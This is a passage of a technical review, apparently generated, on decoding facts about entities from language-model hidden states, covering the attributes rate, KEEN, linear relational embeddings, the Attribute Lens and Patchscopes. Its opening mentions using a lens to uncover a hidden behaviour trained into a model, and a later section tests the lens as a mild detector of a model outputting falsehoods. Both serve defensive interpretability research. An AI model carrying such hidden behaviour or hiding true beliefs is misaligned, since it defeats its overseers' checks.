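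The J++-lens refines this further by combining the backward pass with a more selective average. Petrowitsch and colleagues sort hidden states into eight clusters, compute a Jacobian for each, and give more weight to the clusters whose readings match the right intermediate on a set of practice questions. They then decoded how a modified model's weights differ from the original's, to find a hidden behaviour that had been trained into it. In 12 test settings on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the J++-lens always ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did, and it put one in the top ten 11 times. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the ranking in the typical layer in 10 of the 12 settings, but it rarely improved the ranking that combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many of them. Unlike the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses, the J++-lens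 needs labelled examples, because its practice questions must have known answers.

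## Which facts about an entity can be read from the representation of its name?

A single example, such as decoding "Paris" from the hidden state at the end of "Eiffel Tower", cannot show whether a hidden state describes the entity, so the decoded words have to be counted over many names. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, decoded the hidden states of names in about 1,200 sentences for each of two models and counted how many of the resulting words were related to the entity. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were. Later methods for estimating what a model knows about an entity build on this result.

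### Decoding names in GPT-2 and GPT-J

The sentences come from CounterFact, a set of facts written as unfinished statements. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the entity is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the next word should be "Apple". The two models were the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). For each model, the researchers drew a random sample of sentences that it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. The results therefore cover only entities about which the model got at least one fact right.

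The researchers read the subject representation, which is the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, is split into the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the hidden state at "nea" can contain information from all four. To check this choice, they let the final position of the sentence attend to only one part of the name and blocked the rest. The probability of GPT-2's answer typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent when the last token was blocked, but usually changed little when it stayed available.

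The study prints some of the highest-scoring tokens for several entities:

| Model and layer | Entity | Decoded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 40 | Iron Man | 3, 2, Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, comics, suit, armor, Tony, Mark, Stark, 2020 |
| GPT-2, layer 40 | Sukarno | Indonesia, Buddhist, Thailand, government, Museum, Palace, Bangkok, Jakarta |
| GPT-J, layer 22 | Joe Montana | career, National, football, NFL, Award, retired, quarterback, throws, Field |

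Sukarno was the first president of Indonesia, and Joe Montana is a retired American football quarterback. Neither "Iron" nor "Man" alone suggests Marvel or Tony Stark, the civilian name of the superhero Iron Man. To connect "Iron Man" with either, GPT-2 has to combine the two words and add something it learned in training.

The lists change with depth. For Mark Messier, a Canadian ice hockey player, GPT-2's tokens at layer 25 include "Jr", "Sr", "Junior" and "High". At layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and three teams he played for, "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers". "Jr" and "Sr", which are still on the list at layer 40, look like predictions of the next token because they often follow a person's name. One state can therefore hold both a description of the entity and a prediction of the next word.

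### The attributes rate

People often disagree about whether two words are related, so Geva and colleagues replaced human judgement with an automatic score, the attributes rate. For each entity s, they calculated it in four steps:

1. Search the English Wikipedia for the entity's name and take 100 paragraphs. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.
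2. Keep only paragraphs that contain the exact name in their text or in the title of their page or section. This stops a paragraph about the 2004 Summer Olympics from counting for the 2020 Summer Olympics. On average, 58 paragraphs remained per entity for GPT-2 and 54 for GPT-J.
3. Split the paragraphs into the model's tokens, and remove duplicates, common words such as "the", and tokens with fewer than three characters. The result is the candidate set A_s, which had 1,154 tokens on average for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.
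4. Decode the hidden state, take the set T of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculate the share of them that is in A_s:

attributes rate = |T ∩ A_s| / |T| × 100%

The twelve tokens printed for Iron Man show how the rate is calculated. Nine are plausibly related to the character: "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "comics", "suit", "armor", "Tony", "Mark" and "Stark". If the candidate set contained these nine and none of the numbers, the rate would be 9/12, or 75 per cent. This is only an example, because the printed tokens are a selection and the real score uses 50. The tokens "2" and "3" could never count because they are too short for the candidate set, even though they match the film titles *Iron Man 2* and *Iron Man 3*.

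A candidate set of 1,154 tokens covers about 2.3 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, so 50 tokens drawn at random would include about one match. In both models, the rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers and came close to 50 per cent, or about 25 matches. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher there than at the first token of the name, the token just after the name, or the end of the sentence. The token just after the name can also draw on the whole name, so its lower rate suggests that the models gather information about an entity mainly at the end of the name.

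Some of the matches might come from the words in the name, before any layer has processed them. "Roman Republic", for instance, contains "Roman", and a vector for "Roman" could easily decode to "Rome". Geva and colleagues tested this by decoding the static embedding of each token in a name, and also the average of those embeddings.

| What is decoded | Attributes rate in GPT-2 (%) | Attributes rate in GPT-J (%) |
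|---|---|---|
| 50 random tokens (expected value) | about 2 | about 2 |
| Mean embedding of the name's tokens | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| Best single token embedding in the name | 19.3 | 28.6 |
| Subject representation, upper layers | close to 50 | close to 50 |

The third row favours the embeddings because it uses whichever token of each name scored best. The layers still add a good deal, but in GPT-J that token's embedding alone gives more than half of the final rate. A good part of what looks like knowledge about the entity may therefore be knowledge about a word in its name.

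### How much does a high rate prove?

A token counts as a match if it occurs in text about the entity, even if it doesn't name a true attribute. The list for Sukarno includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which belong to the right region but the wrong country. "Thailand" counts if it appears in a paragraph that mentions Sukarno. The tokens for Mark Messier include "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams he often played against but never played for. Such words are associations and would mislead anyone who read the list as facts.

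The rate also doesn't measure whether the list contains the particular attribute needed to complete the sentence. Geva and colleagues measured this in cases where an attention layer supplied the answer. In the subject representation, the right answer had an average rank of about 1,000 out of roughly 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks can make an average like this much worse, but it still shows that the answer is often outside the top 50, and attention then has to select it.

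Another weakness is that many matches are not specific to the entity. "Career", "Award" and "National" would suit almost any successful athlete and probably appear in all such athletes' candidate sets. A model could score well even if it encoded only that Joe Montana played some sport. One test would be to score each entity's tokens against the candidate set of another entity of the same kind, such as a different quarterback. If these scores were close to the original ones, most of the match rate would reflect the category. The comparisons with embeddings and other positions cannot rule this out, because the layers may compute the category at the end of the name just as they might retrieve facts about the individual.

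The score can also miss correct words. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, object that exact matching rejects tokens that mean the same as a candidate but are spelled differently. They compare meanings instead, using a model called Sentence-BERT to turn words into vectors. A token counts if the cosine between its vector and that of any candidate is at least 0.7. This accepts synonyms, but it also makes accidental matches more common, because each token has hundreds of candidates it could be close to by chance. Rates from this version are not comparable with the original 50 per cent.

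The logit lens reads late layers better than early ones, so the rate could rise with depth even if the information had been there from the start. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps increasing in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

The first reason is convincing for GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens is not badly matched to the embeddings. Together, the two reasons support a real increase between the start and the end of the network. They are weaker evidence about the layers in between. The R-lens could read some facts many layers earlier than the Jacobian lens, so some of the gradual increase in GPT-2 and GPT-J may also reflect information that was present earlier in a form the plain lens could not read.

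### Recalling a fact or guessing from the name

Even a true attribute may not come from knowledge about the entity. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may only have learned that her name sounds Swedish. Experiments that keep every correct answer include both cases.

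To find out how common this is, the researchers examined the 1,209 CounterFact sentences that GPT-2 completes correctly. In one test, they gave the model a sentence of the form "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether the original answer was among the top ten predictions. If it was, the name alone could have produced the answer. In a second test, they replaced the name with "He", "She" or "It". If the answer was still in the top ten, the wording of the sentence could have produced it.

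The tests flagged 510 sentences: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Saynova and colleagues also used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each entity is. About 365 sentences concern entities with fewer than 1,000 views, which GPT-2 is unlikely to have memorised, and 172 of these sentences were already among the 510. The researchers classify 478 sentences as probable recall. A flag shows only that a shortcut exists, and GPT-2 may still have memorised the fact. The tests also miss some shortcuts.

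GPT-2 can answer confidently from these shortcuts when it has no fact to recall. Saynova and colleagues generated names that match no entry in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the top three predictions for at least five wordings of the same question. GPT-2 confidently predicted that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan, apparently because of the name. For Balo Windhair, it confidently predicted Canada, which it also predicts when a pronoun replaces the name.

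When a sentence starts with the entity's name, only one of these two shortcuts, the name itself, can contribute to the attributes rate. Information only flows forwards, so the state at the end of the name contains nothing about the words that follow, and the wording of the question cannot explain what the lens finds there. The name test flagged 175 sentences (14 per cent of the total), which is probably an undercount because the test works only for a few relations that link people to places or languages.

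The study by Geva and colleagues also shows signs of the name shortcut. They decoded the weights of attention heads that often supplied the right answer, to see which words each head links. One head in layer 31 of GPT-2 links "oglu" to "Turkish", "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "stadt" to "Germany". These links between pieces of names and nationalities apply to anyone with such a name. Low scores for static embeddings don't rule out the shortcut, because a name may look Turkish only after the layers have combined its pieces. Cases such as Mark Messier's link to hockey are harder to explain this way, since nothing in his name suggests the sport.

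A language model can guess a fact about an unfamiliar person by recalling facts about other people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method that asks a model for famous people with the same name and combines their nationalities. With 99 countries to choose from, the method named the right one 82 per cent of the time, clearly better than asking for the nationality in the usual way. Because this is a prompting method, it doesn't show what happens in the hidden states, but it suggests how the layers might get from an unfamiliar name to a list of real places.

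A name can affect the decoded words even when the text gives the model no facts to retrieve about its bearer. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, varied only the first name in prompts about fellowships, hiring, lending and medical assessment. They read the probabilities of selected adjectives at an intermediate layer of three recent models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and combined them into a score:

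S = Σ P(a) w(a)

P(a) is the probability of adjective a, and w(a) is a fixed weight for how strongly the adjective supports the judgement. For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. The researchers paired names that are a single token in all three models with names that need two or three tokens. They matched the names in each pair on frequency, length and association with gender and ethnicity, and used half of the 200 pairs to set up the measure and the rest to test it. Scores differed systematically between single-token and multi-token names, both overall and within each of the eight demographic groups.

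Nayeem and Rafiei don't conclude that splitting a name causes the difference, because the models may have seen some of the names more often in training. Still, anyone who compares decoded words across people should check how the tokenizer splits their names, because whether a name is split is related to the gender and race associated with it. Among nearly 500,000 first names, about 23,000 are a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of being in this group were 3.4 times as high for names associated with men as for names associated with women. The odds for names associated with Black Americans were 0.42 times those for names associated with non-Hispanic White Americans.

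### Estimating how much a model knows

The attributes rate needs a Wikipedia-based word list for every entity. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, try to predict from the hidden state alone how many questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. Their method, KEEN (short for Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), gives the model the text "This document describes" followed by a name. It takes the states at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way up, rescales them and averages them into a vector z. A linear probe then turns z into a number between 0 and 1:

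predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Here θ is a list of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training target is the model's accuracy on questions about the entity. For example, Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so his target is 0.67. The data covered 3,472 entities with an average of 5.3 questions each, and the test entities did not appear in training.

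The researchers trained three versions of the probe. The first uses the hidden states, the second uses their projections onto the whole vocabulary, and the third uses only the 50 tokens that mattered most in the second. They tested six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Input to the predictor | Correlation with accuracy, range over six models |
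|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.25–0.32 |
| Output of the last MLP layer | 0.49–0.59 |
| Output of the last attention layer | 0.50–0.63 |
| Scores of 50 vocabulary tokens | 0.48–0.64 |
| Scores of all vocabulary tokens | 0.58–0.68 |
| Hidden states | 0.58–0.68 |

The results in the last two rows are nearly identical, as expected. Apart from normalisation, the projection multiplies the state by a matrix with far more rows than columns, which normally loses no information, and a linear probe can use the result about as well as the original. The 50-token version is somewhat less accurate but more informative about vocabulary projection, because a person can read its 50 tokens and see which kinds of entity the model knows well or badly.

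KEEN also predicted the accuracy of longer texts. Gottesman and Geva scored generated biographies with FActScore, which splits each biography into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The correlations between KEEN's predictions and these scores were between 0.66 and 0.77 for the two models tested, Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B. Probes trained only on short questions still reached a correlation of about 0.6 on the biographies, which suggests that they had learned something more general than the format of the questions.

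KEEN might merely detect how famous an entity is. The low correlations for raw page views are only weak evidence against this, because a few very popular pages dominate the counts. When the researchers took the logarithm of the page views, with a threshold, this baseline nearly matched KEEN on Vicuna's biographies (0.65 against 0.66), but KEEN stayed ahead in all the other comparisons.

Further training provides better evidence. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, those entities' KEEN scores rose, while the scores of others tended to fall. The entities' fame had not changed, so the change in scores must have come from a change in the model.

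The KEEN results add to the attributes rate by linking the model's states to its behaviour. The state at the end of an entity's name predicts how well the model will answer questions about that entity. However, a high KEEN score does not show which facts the state contains. It also cannot separate recall from guessing, because the training target counts a lucky guess from the name as a correct answer.

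### Decoding the whole name

So far, every decoded item has been a single token. To see whether the state at the end of a name identifies the entity itself, one needs to decode names of several tokens, which the logit lens cannot do. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, introduce the Entity Lens for this purpose. It lets the model do the decoding:

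1. Run the model on a sentence and copy the hidden state at the last token of a name, at a chosen layer.
2. Start a new run and insert this state where the embedding of an input token would normally go.
3. Add a second vector that tells the model to write out a name. Training finds one such vector for each layer, and the model's weights stay fixed.
4. Let the model generate text, and count a success only if the output matches the original name exactly.

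The test names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news sentences with marked names, and 87 per cent of the names have two or more tokens. The best models, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, reproduced up to 65 per cent of the names exactly. States from the middle layers worked best. The score is a lower limit, because exact matching counts "New York City" as an error if the sentence had "NYC", and many failures were close in meaning to the right name. Frequent names were easier to decode than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens.

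As a control, Morand and colleagues repeated the experiment with random three-token sequences from the same texts, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9 per cent of them. The researchers conclude that language models have specific mechanisms for representing entities. A simpler explanation is that the large gap could arise because names are predictable. A model that gets "York" and a few hints about an American city can fill in "New", but such knowledge doesn't help with a random sequence. The control therefore shows that the state usually contains enough to identify a name, but not that it contains every token of it.

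In a second experiment, Phi-2 also had access to the original sentence, and its success rate rose from 64 to 93 per cent. Morand and colleagues take this to mean that the last token's state does not, in general, contain the full name. This makes sense because the model can attend to earlier tokens, so it gains little by copying their spelling forward. For the random sequences, access to the sentence raised the success rate to only 19 per cent, even though the model just had to find the right place and copy three tokens.

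### Evidence from newer models

The attributes rate of nearly 50 per cent still comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. Choe and colleagues ran the closest replication, on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Using 100 correctly completed facts, they computed their meaning-based version of the rate on the model's 50 highest-scoring output tokens. They then zeroed the attention or MLP updates at the last token of the name, five layers at a time.

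In each of the four models the study features, blocking some of the early layers sharply reduced the rate, though the part of the layer that mattered differed between model families. So in newer models too, the appearance of words related to an entity depends on early processing of its name. But the study did not decode the state at every layer, so it does not show whether the rate climbs across layers as it did in GPT-2. Qwen's hidden states may also decode to a Chinese word for an attribute, which would not be among the candidates taken from the English Wikipedia.

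In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested the broader account on three multilingual models but did not measure the attributes rate. They corrupted the entity's name with noise, then restored individual states to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the MLP output at the last token of the name had a strong effect in EuroLLM and mT5, as in English models, but not in XGLM, so this position may not be important in every model.

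Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) report a less favourable result in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on texts from different fields and tested which metrics reflected how much each copy knew about artificial intelligence. The entities were technical terms such as "reinforcement learning", and the candidate set for each term contained the 1,200 most frequent tokens from sentences about it. The attributes rate in the last layer did not correlate with performance on a separate test of the subject, and the same was true for GPT-2 XL. In another experiment, which followed GPT-2 XL during training, the rate did move in the expected direction.

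This result is evidence against the rate as a general test of knowledge, but it provides little evidence about the middle layers. By the last layer, the state has become a prediction of the next token, and the words that follow "reinforcement learning" in a sentence need not describe it. Sharma and colleagues chose the last layer because they found intermediate layers hard to compare across Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2. Part of the difficulty may be their formula for intermediate layers, which multiplies the state by the input embedding matrix. That matrix is also the unembedding matrix in GPT-2, but not in Llama-2. A fair test on models with two separate matrices would use the unembedding matrix, preferably with one of the corrected lenses.

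## Can one chosen attribute be decoded, and is the decoding linear?

The words decoded at the end of a name describe the entity in general. The attribute needed to complete a particular sentence is often far down the list, with an average rank of 999.5 in the cases that Geva and colleagues examined, so the later layers must select it. For many relations, researchers can imitate this selection with one matrix and one constant vector, and so decode a chosen attribute from the name alone. For others, such as a company's chief executive, the same method almost always fails, even when the model gives the correct answer.

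### How attention selects the answer

Geva and colleagues looked for the selection at the last position of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Only attention can bring information there from the name. At each layer, they took the whole attention update a to the last position, projected it onto the vocabulary by itself, and compared two tokens:

t′ = the highest-scoring token in W_U a

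t* = the token that the model finally predicts

An extraction event occurs at a layer when the top token of its attention update is the answer, such as "Apple" for "Beats Music is owned by". Of the 1,209 GPT-2 queries, 68.2 per cent had an event in at least one layer. The same test on MLP updates gave 31.3 per cent. Since the answer ranks first in the attention update at an event, attention does much more than copy the top word of the subject representation.

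The researchers then stopped the last position from attending to parts of the sentence:

| Positions hidden from the last position | Queries with an extraction event (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2 |
| The last token of the name | 37.7 |
| The whole name | 30.2 |
| Everything outside the name, including the last position itself | 31.5 |
| Everything except the last token of the name and the last position itself | 44.4 |

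Hiding the name cuts the rate by more than half, and so does hiding the rest of the sentence, which specifies the attribute. Some events still occur without the name. A few of these may come from information about the name that reached the last position through the words in between. Others may be guesses based on the wording, like those Saynova and colleagues found with their pronoun test.

Selection also depends on what the earlier layers have added to the name. When Geva and colleagues fed the attention layers the name's hidden states from an early layer instead of the current one, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

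### One linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated this selection is. Let s be the subject representation of "Miles Davis" at some middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis plays the", which decodes to "trumpet". Everything the model computes in between is a function o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the text. This function runs through many nonlinear layers. The researchers' hypothesis is that, for a fixed relation, it is nevertheless close to an affine map:

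o ≈ W s + b

The same W and b should work for every subject, mapping Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch to "tuba". Hernandez and colleagues call this map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a name from earlier work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton.

They do not train the map. They take eight example subjects, compute the Jacobian J_i of F at each one, and average:

W = mean of J_i

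b = mean of (F(s_i, c_i) − J_i s_i)

Each term is the tangent to the model's computation at one example. The Jacobian lens, introduced three years later, also averages slopes, but over ordinary text instead of examples of one relation.

Slopes measured at single points turn out to be too small. For four relations that the researchers checked, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as W predicted. They therefore multiply W by a constant β:

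LRE(s) = β W s + b

Setting β to 2.25 instead of 1 raised average agreement with GPT-J from 43 to 59 per cent.

A toy example shows the whole path from subject vector to word. The hidden states have three numbers. The first stands for France, the second for Italy, and the third is positive for cities and negative for nationalities. The state at "France" is (1, 0, −0.5), and the state at "Italy" is (0, 1, −0.5). The relation is "capital of", and the only example subject is France. After "The capital of France is", the final state is (1.1, 0.1, 1), which decodes to "Paris". Suppose the Jacobian has slopes of 0.4 from the first number to the first and from the second to the second, and zeros elsewhere. Then

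W s_France = (0.4, 0, 0)

b = (1.1, 0.1, 1) − (0.4, 0, 0) = (0.7, 0.1, 1)

For Italy, W s is (0, 0.4, 0). The map gives (0.7, 0.5, 1) with β = 1 and (0.7, 1.0, 1) with β = 2.25. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix, again without normalisation, gives these logits:

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens on "Italy" | LRE, β = 1 | LRE, β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
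| Rome | (0, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| French | (2, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Italian | (0, 2, −1) | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The logit lens ranks "Italian" first. With β = 1, the map gives "Paris", because its constant comes from the French example and outweighs the subject's contribution. With β = 2.25, it gives "Rome", although Italy was not among the examples. The constant shifts the output from nationalities to cities, and W s determines which country the city is in.

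### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on 47 relations with more than 10,000 subject–object pairs and kept only the pairs that the model completes correctly. Most of the relations are factual. The rest cover common sense, social bias and language, such as the relation between an adjective and its superlative.

The first test, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own prediction. On GPT-J it exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of the relations. In October 2026, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, and found a similar spread:

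| Relation | Faithfulness in GPT-J (%) | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 84–87 | 88 |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81 | 95 |
| Person to occupation | 41–46 | 71 |
| Company to chief executive | under 6 | 5 |
| Person to father | not in the published text | 7 |

The GPT-J ranges cover different wordings of the prompt, but the wording made little difference. The OLMo figures may be slightly too high because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

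On GPT-J, the LRE was more faithful than three simpler alternatives: the logit lens applied to the same state, adding a constant vector without a matrix, and a linear regression on the same number of examples. The LRE did much worse when applied to the embedding of the subject's token, before any layer had processed it, so the map depends on what the earlier layers add.

None of the methods got above 6 per cent for chief executives at any layer, although GPT-J could name them for 69 companies. The relations that failed most clearly have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such sets of answers are too large for one layer to encode linearly. The failures may also be partly due to how the linear maps were estimated. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps with far more examples per relation and decoded attributes of companies with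 a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58, where 1 would mean the right answer always came first. This average covers several attributes, so it does not show that chief executives in particular are linearly decodable.

Scoring only the first token of an answer distorts some of these results. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo's answer to the question of where they studied begins with "University", and a map that always returns this token is marked correct for all 54. Rohweder and colleagues also found two relations with perfect scores whose answers were years. OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space before the digits, so the map matched the model's first token just by predicting a space. After a correction, the scores fell to 74 and 79 per cent.

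The second test, causality, runs the map backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the final state o′ of a real guitarist, Cat Stevens, and compute a change to the subject representation:

Δs = W† (o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions in which W has a large effect, because a full inverse would divide by numbers close to zero and add a lot of noise to the edit. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average, and on the relations shown it worked about as well as inserting Cat Stevens's actual hidden state. Across relations, causality and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.84.

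Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, perhaps partly because an edit only has to go in the right direction and can overshoot without harm. In the toy example, changing Italy to France takes a step of (1, −1, 0). Inverting the too-small slopes gives (2.5, −2.5, 0), which has the same direction but is 2.5 times as long. Hernandez and colleagues found that their edits worked better with this extra length.

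### The Attribute Lens

Applying the map before the unembedding turns the logit lens into a lens for one relation, which Hernandez and colleagues call the Attribute Lens:

Attribute Lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(β W h + b))

With W as the identity, β = 1 and b = 0, this is the ordinary logit lens, which shows guesses at the next word. The researchers give the example "Bill Bradley was a", about a former US senator who had earlier played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. From GPT-J's hidden states for this text, a lens built for sports decodes basketball, and one built for universities decodes Princeton.

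The lens can also recover a fact that the model does not output. The researchers built 11,891 prompts that twice make a false statement, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence again. An equal number make the statement once and tell the model to repeat it exactly. GPT-J almost always continues with the false answer. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England":

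| Prompt and reading | True answer ranked first (%) | True answer in the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's output | 2 | 41 |
| Repeated falsehood, Attribute Lens | 54 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat, model's output | 3 | 25 |
| Instruction to repeat, Attribute Lens | 63 | 78 |

These prompts are a mild test of whether the lens can detect deception, because the model was continuing a pattern or following an instruction when it output "Oslo". They do show that the hidden state at "England" still leads to "London", even after text that contradicts it.

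For the sport that a person plays, the map works on GPT-J states from layer 7 to layer 17 and then suddenly fails. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that information about the next word replaces the description of the entity in later states. They tested this by removing "plays the sport of" from the examples, so that "basketball" came directly after "LeBron James". With the sport as the next word, the sudden failure disappeared.

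### Letting the model do the decoding

A linear map will miss attributes that the model extracts nonlinearly. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own layers as the decoder, copying a hidden state from one run into a second run with a different prompt. To find the largest city in the United States, it takes the hidden state at "States" in an ordinary sentence, inserts it in place of "x" in "The largest city in x", and lets the model continue. The decoding succeeds if the next 20 tokens contain "New York City". The Entity Lens works similarly, but with a trained vector in place of the written prompt.

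The researchers compared this method with a linear probe on 12 relations in GPT-J. The table gives a selection, with accuracy averaged over the layers from which they took the state:

| Relation | Linear probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company to chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Food to country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Country to currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Star to constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
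| Athlete to sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Object to its general category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six relations and significantly worse on one, the last in the table. The comparison favours the Patchscope in two ways. The Patchscope counts as correct if the answer appears after insertion at any layer of the second run, whereas the probe gets one attempt. The probe can also choose only among answers in its training data. Nearly every company has a different chief executive, so the probe could not choose the right answer for most test companies.

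The published comparison of Patchscopes with vocabulary projection tests a different task, predicting the model's next token. The Patchscope's prompt repeated each of several tokens after an arrow, so that the model would repeat the inserted state's token too. On four models, this Patchscope did better than both the logit lens and an affine lens similar to the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards, but all three methods did badly in the first ten layers. The experiment doesn't show whether Patchscopes extract attributes better than a vocabulary projection fitted to the relation, such as the Attribute Lens.

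For chief executives, the gap between 48 per cent and the LRE's under 6 per cent is large, even allowing for the more generous scoring. But it doesn't show that the company's hidden state contains the executive's name, because the state may only identify the company, and the layers of the second run may supply the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information, but they can rule out help from the original sentence, because only the hidden state passes from the first run to the second.

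Descriptions generated this way show when a state begins to identify an entity. For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the chat model Vicuna 13B, states from the first two layers produce "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. At layers 4 and 5 the output describes the title of princess, and at layer 6 it describes Diana.

### Which relations are linear?

Rohweder and colleagues argue that linear decodability depends mostly on what the subject representation makes prominent, and less on the relation. To test this, they predicted the faithfulness of an LRE with a lens that has no information about the relation. Their entity lens uses the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and averages the Jacobians for a few reference entities s_i of the same type, such as other countries. It comes in two versions:

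contrastive: mean of J_i (s − s_i)

non-contrastive: mean of J_i s

The contrastive version is meant to show what sets an entity apart from others of its type, but its results depend on which references are chosen. For French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when the references were eight people with other native languages and 665 when they were eight other French speakers, because the subtraction removed what the French speakers had in common. The non-contrastive version gave ranks of 64 and 55.

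The researchers decoded the entity lens for each subject and recorded the rank of the answer that OLMo gives when asked about the relation. The typical rank was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for chief executives. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the LRE's faithfulness. Controlling for how common the answer tokens were and how many subjects shared each answer hardly changed the correlation.

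The prediction fails at both extremes. A name is rarely "known for" its gender, but the LRE for gender is more faithful than the lens predicts because there are only two possible answers. The LRE for a person's father or mother is less faithful than predicted, because almost every answer is unique. Within a single relation, the lens is also poor at predicting which facts the LRE will get right (median correlation 0.24). Some names lead to the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token is "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen handles whistleblowing cases.

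Results on six other models were weaker, with correlations from 0.43 on GPT-J to 0.69 on Gemma 2 9B. On GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the rank of the answer in the plain logit lens was a better predictor than either entity lens. On Qwen3 8B, the correlation also depended on the prompt, ranging from 0.24 to 0.73 over eight versions of the neutral prompt, which the researchers tried after the first one gave a low result. The attributes rate did not predict faithfulness in any of the seven models, and in Gemma 2 the correlation was −0.55. A long list of related words is therefore a poor sign that a linear map can extract a specific attribute.

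Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) examined how linearity varies with model, layer and wording in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. Their subjects are whole sentences, such as "The capital city of Laos is Vienna", and their relations are questions about the sentence's language, tense, truth or subjectivity. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state of the sentence alone, the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers when asked the question. The probe needs no labelled data because it is trained to match the model's answers, right or wrong.

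In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's top answers closely matched the model's, with F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement). In Gemma-2-2B, F1 was 0.90 for truth but only 0.62 for language. Language and tense were already decodable in early layers, whereas decoding of truth and subjectivity peaked in Llama's middle layers.

The effect of wording depended on the model. Asking the language question in Italian instead of English lowered Llama's score by 6.7 points, and asking it in Italian or Spanish lowered Gemma's by about 12.5 points. Replacing "True" and "False" with "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" made no difference in Llama but changed Gemma's scores noticeably, especially in early layers. An LRE came close to the probe only on truth, so a better-fitted linear map may still succeed where an LRE fails.

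### How much does the map itself supply?

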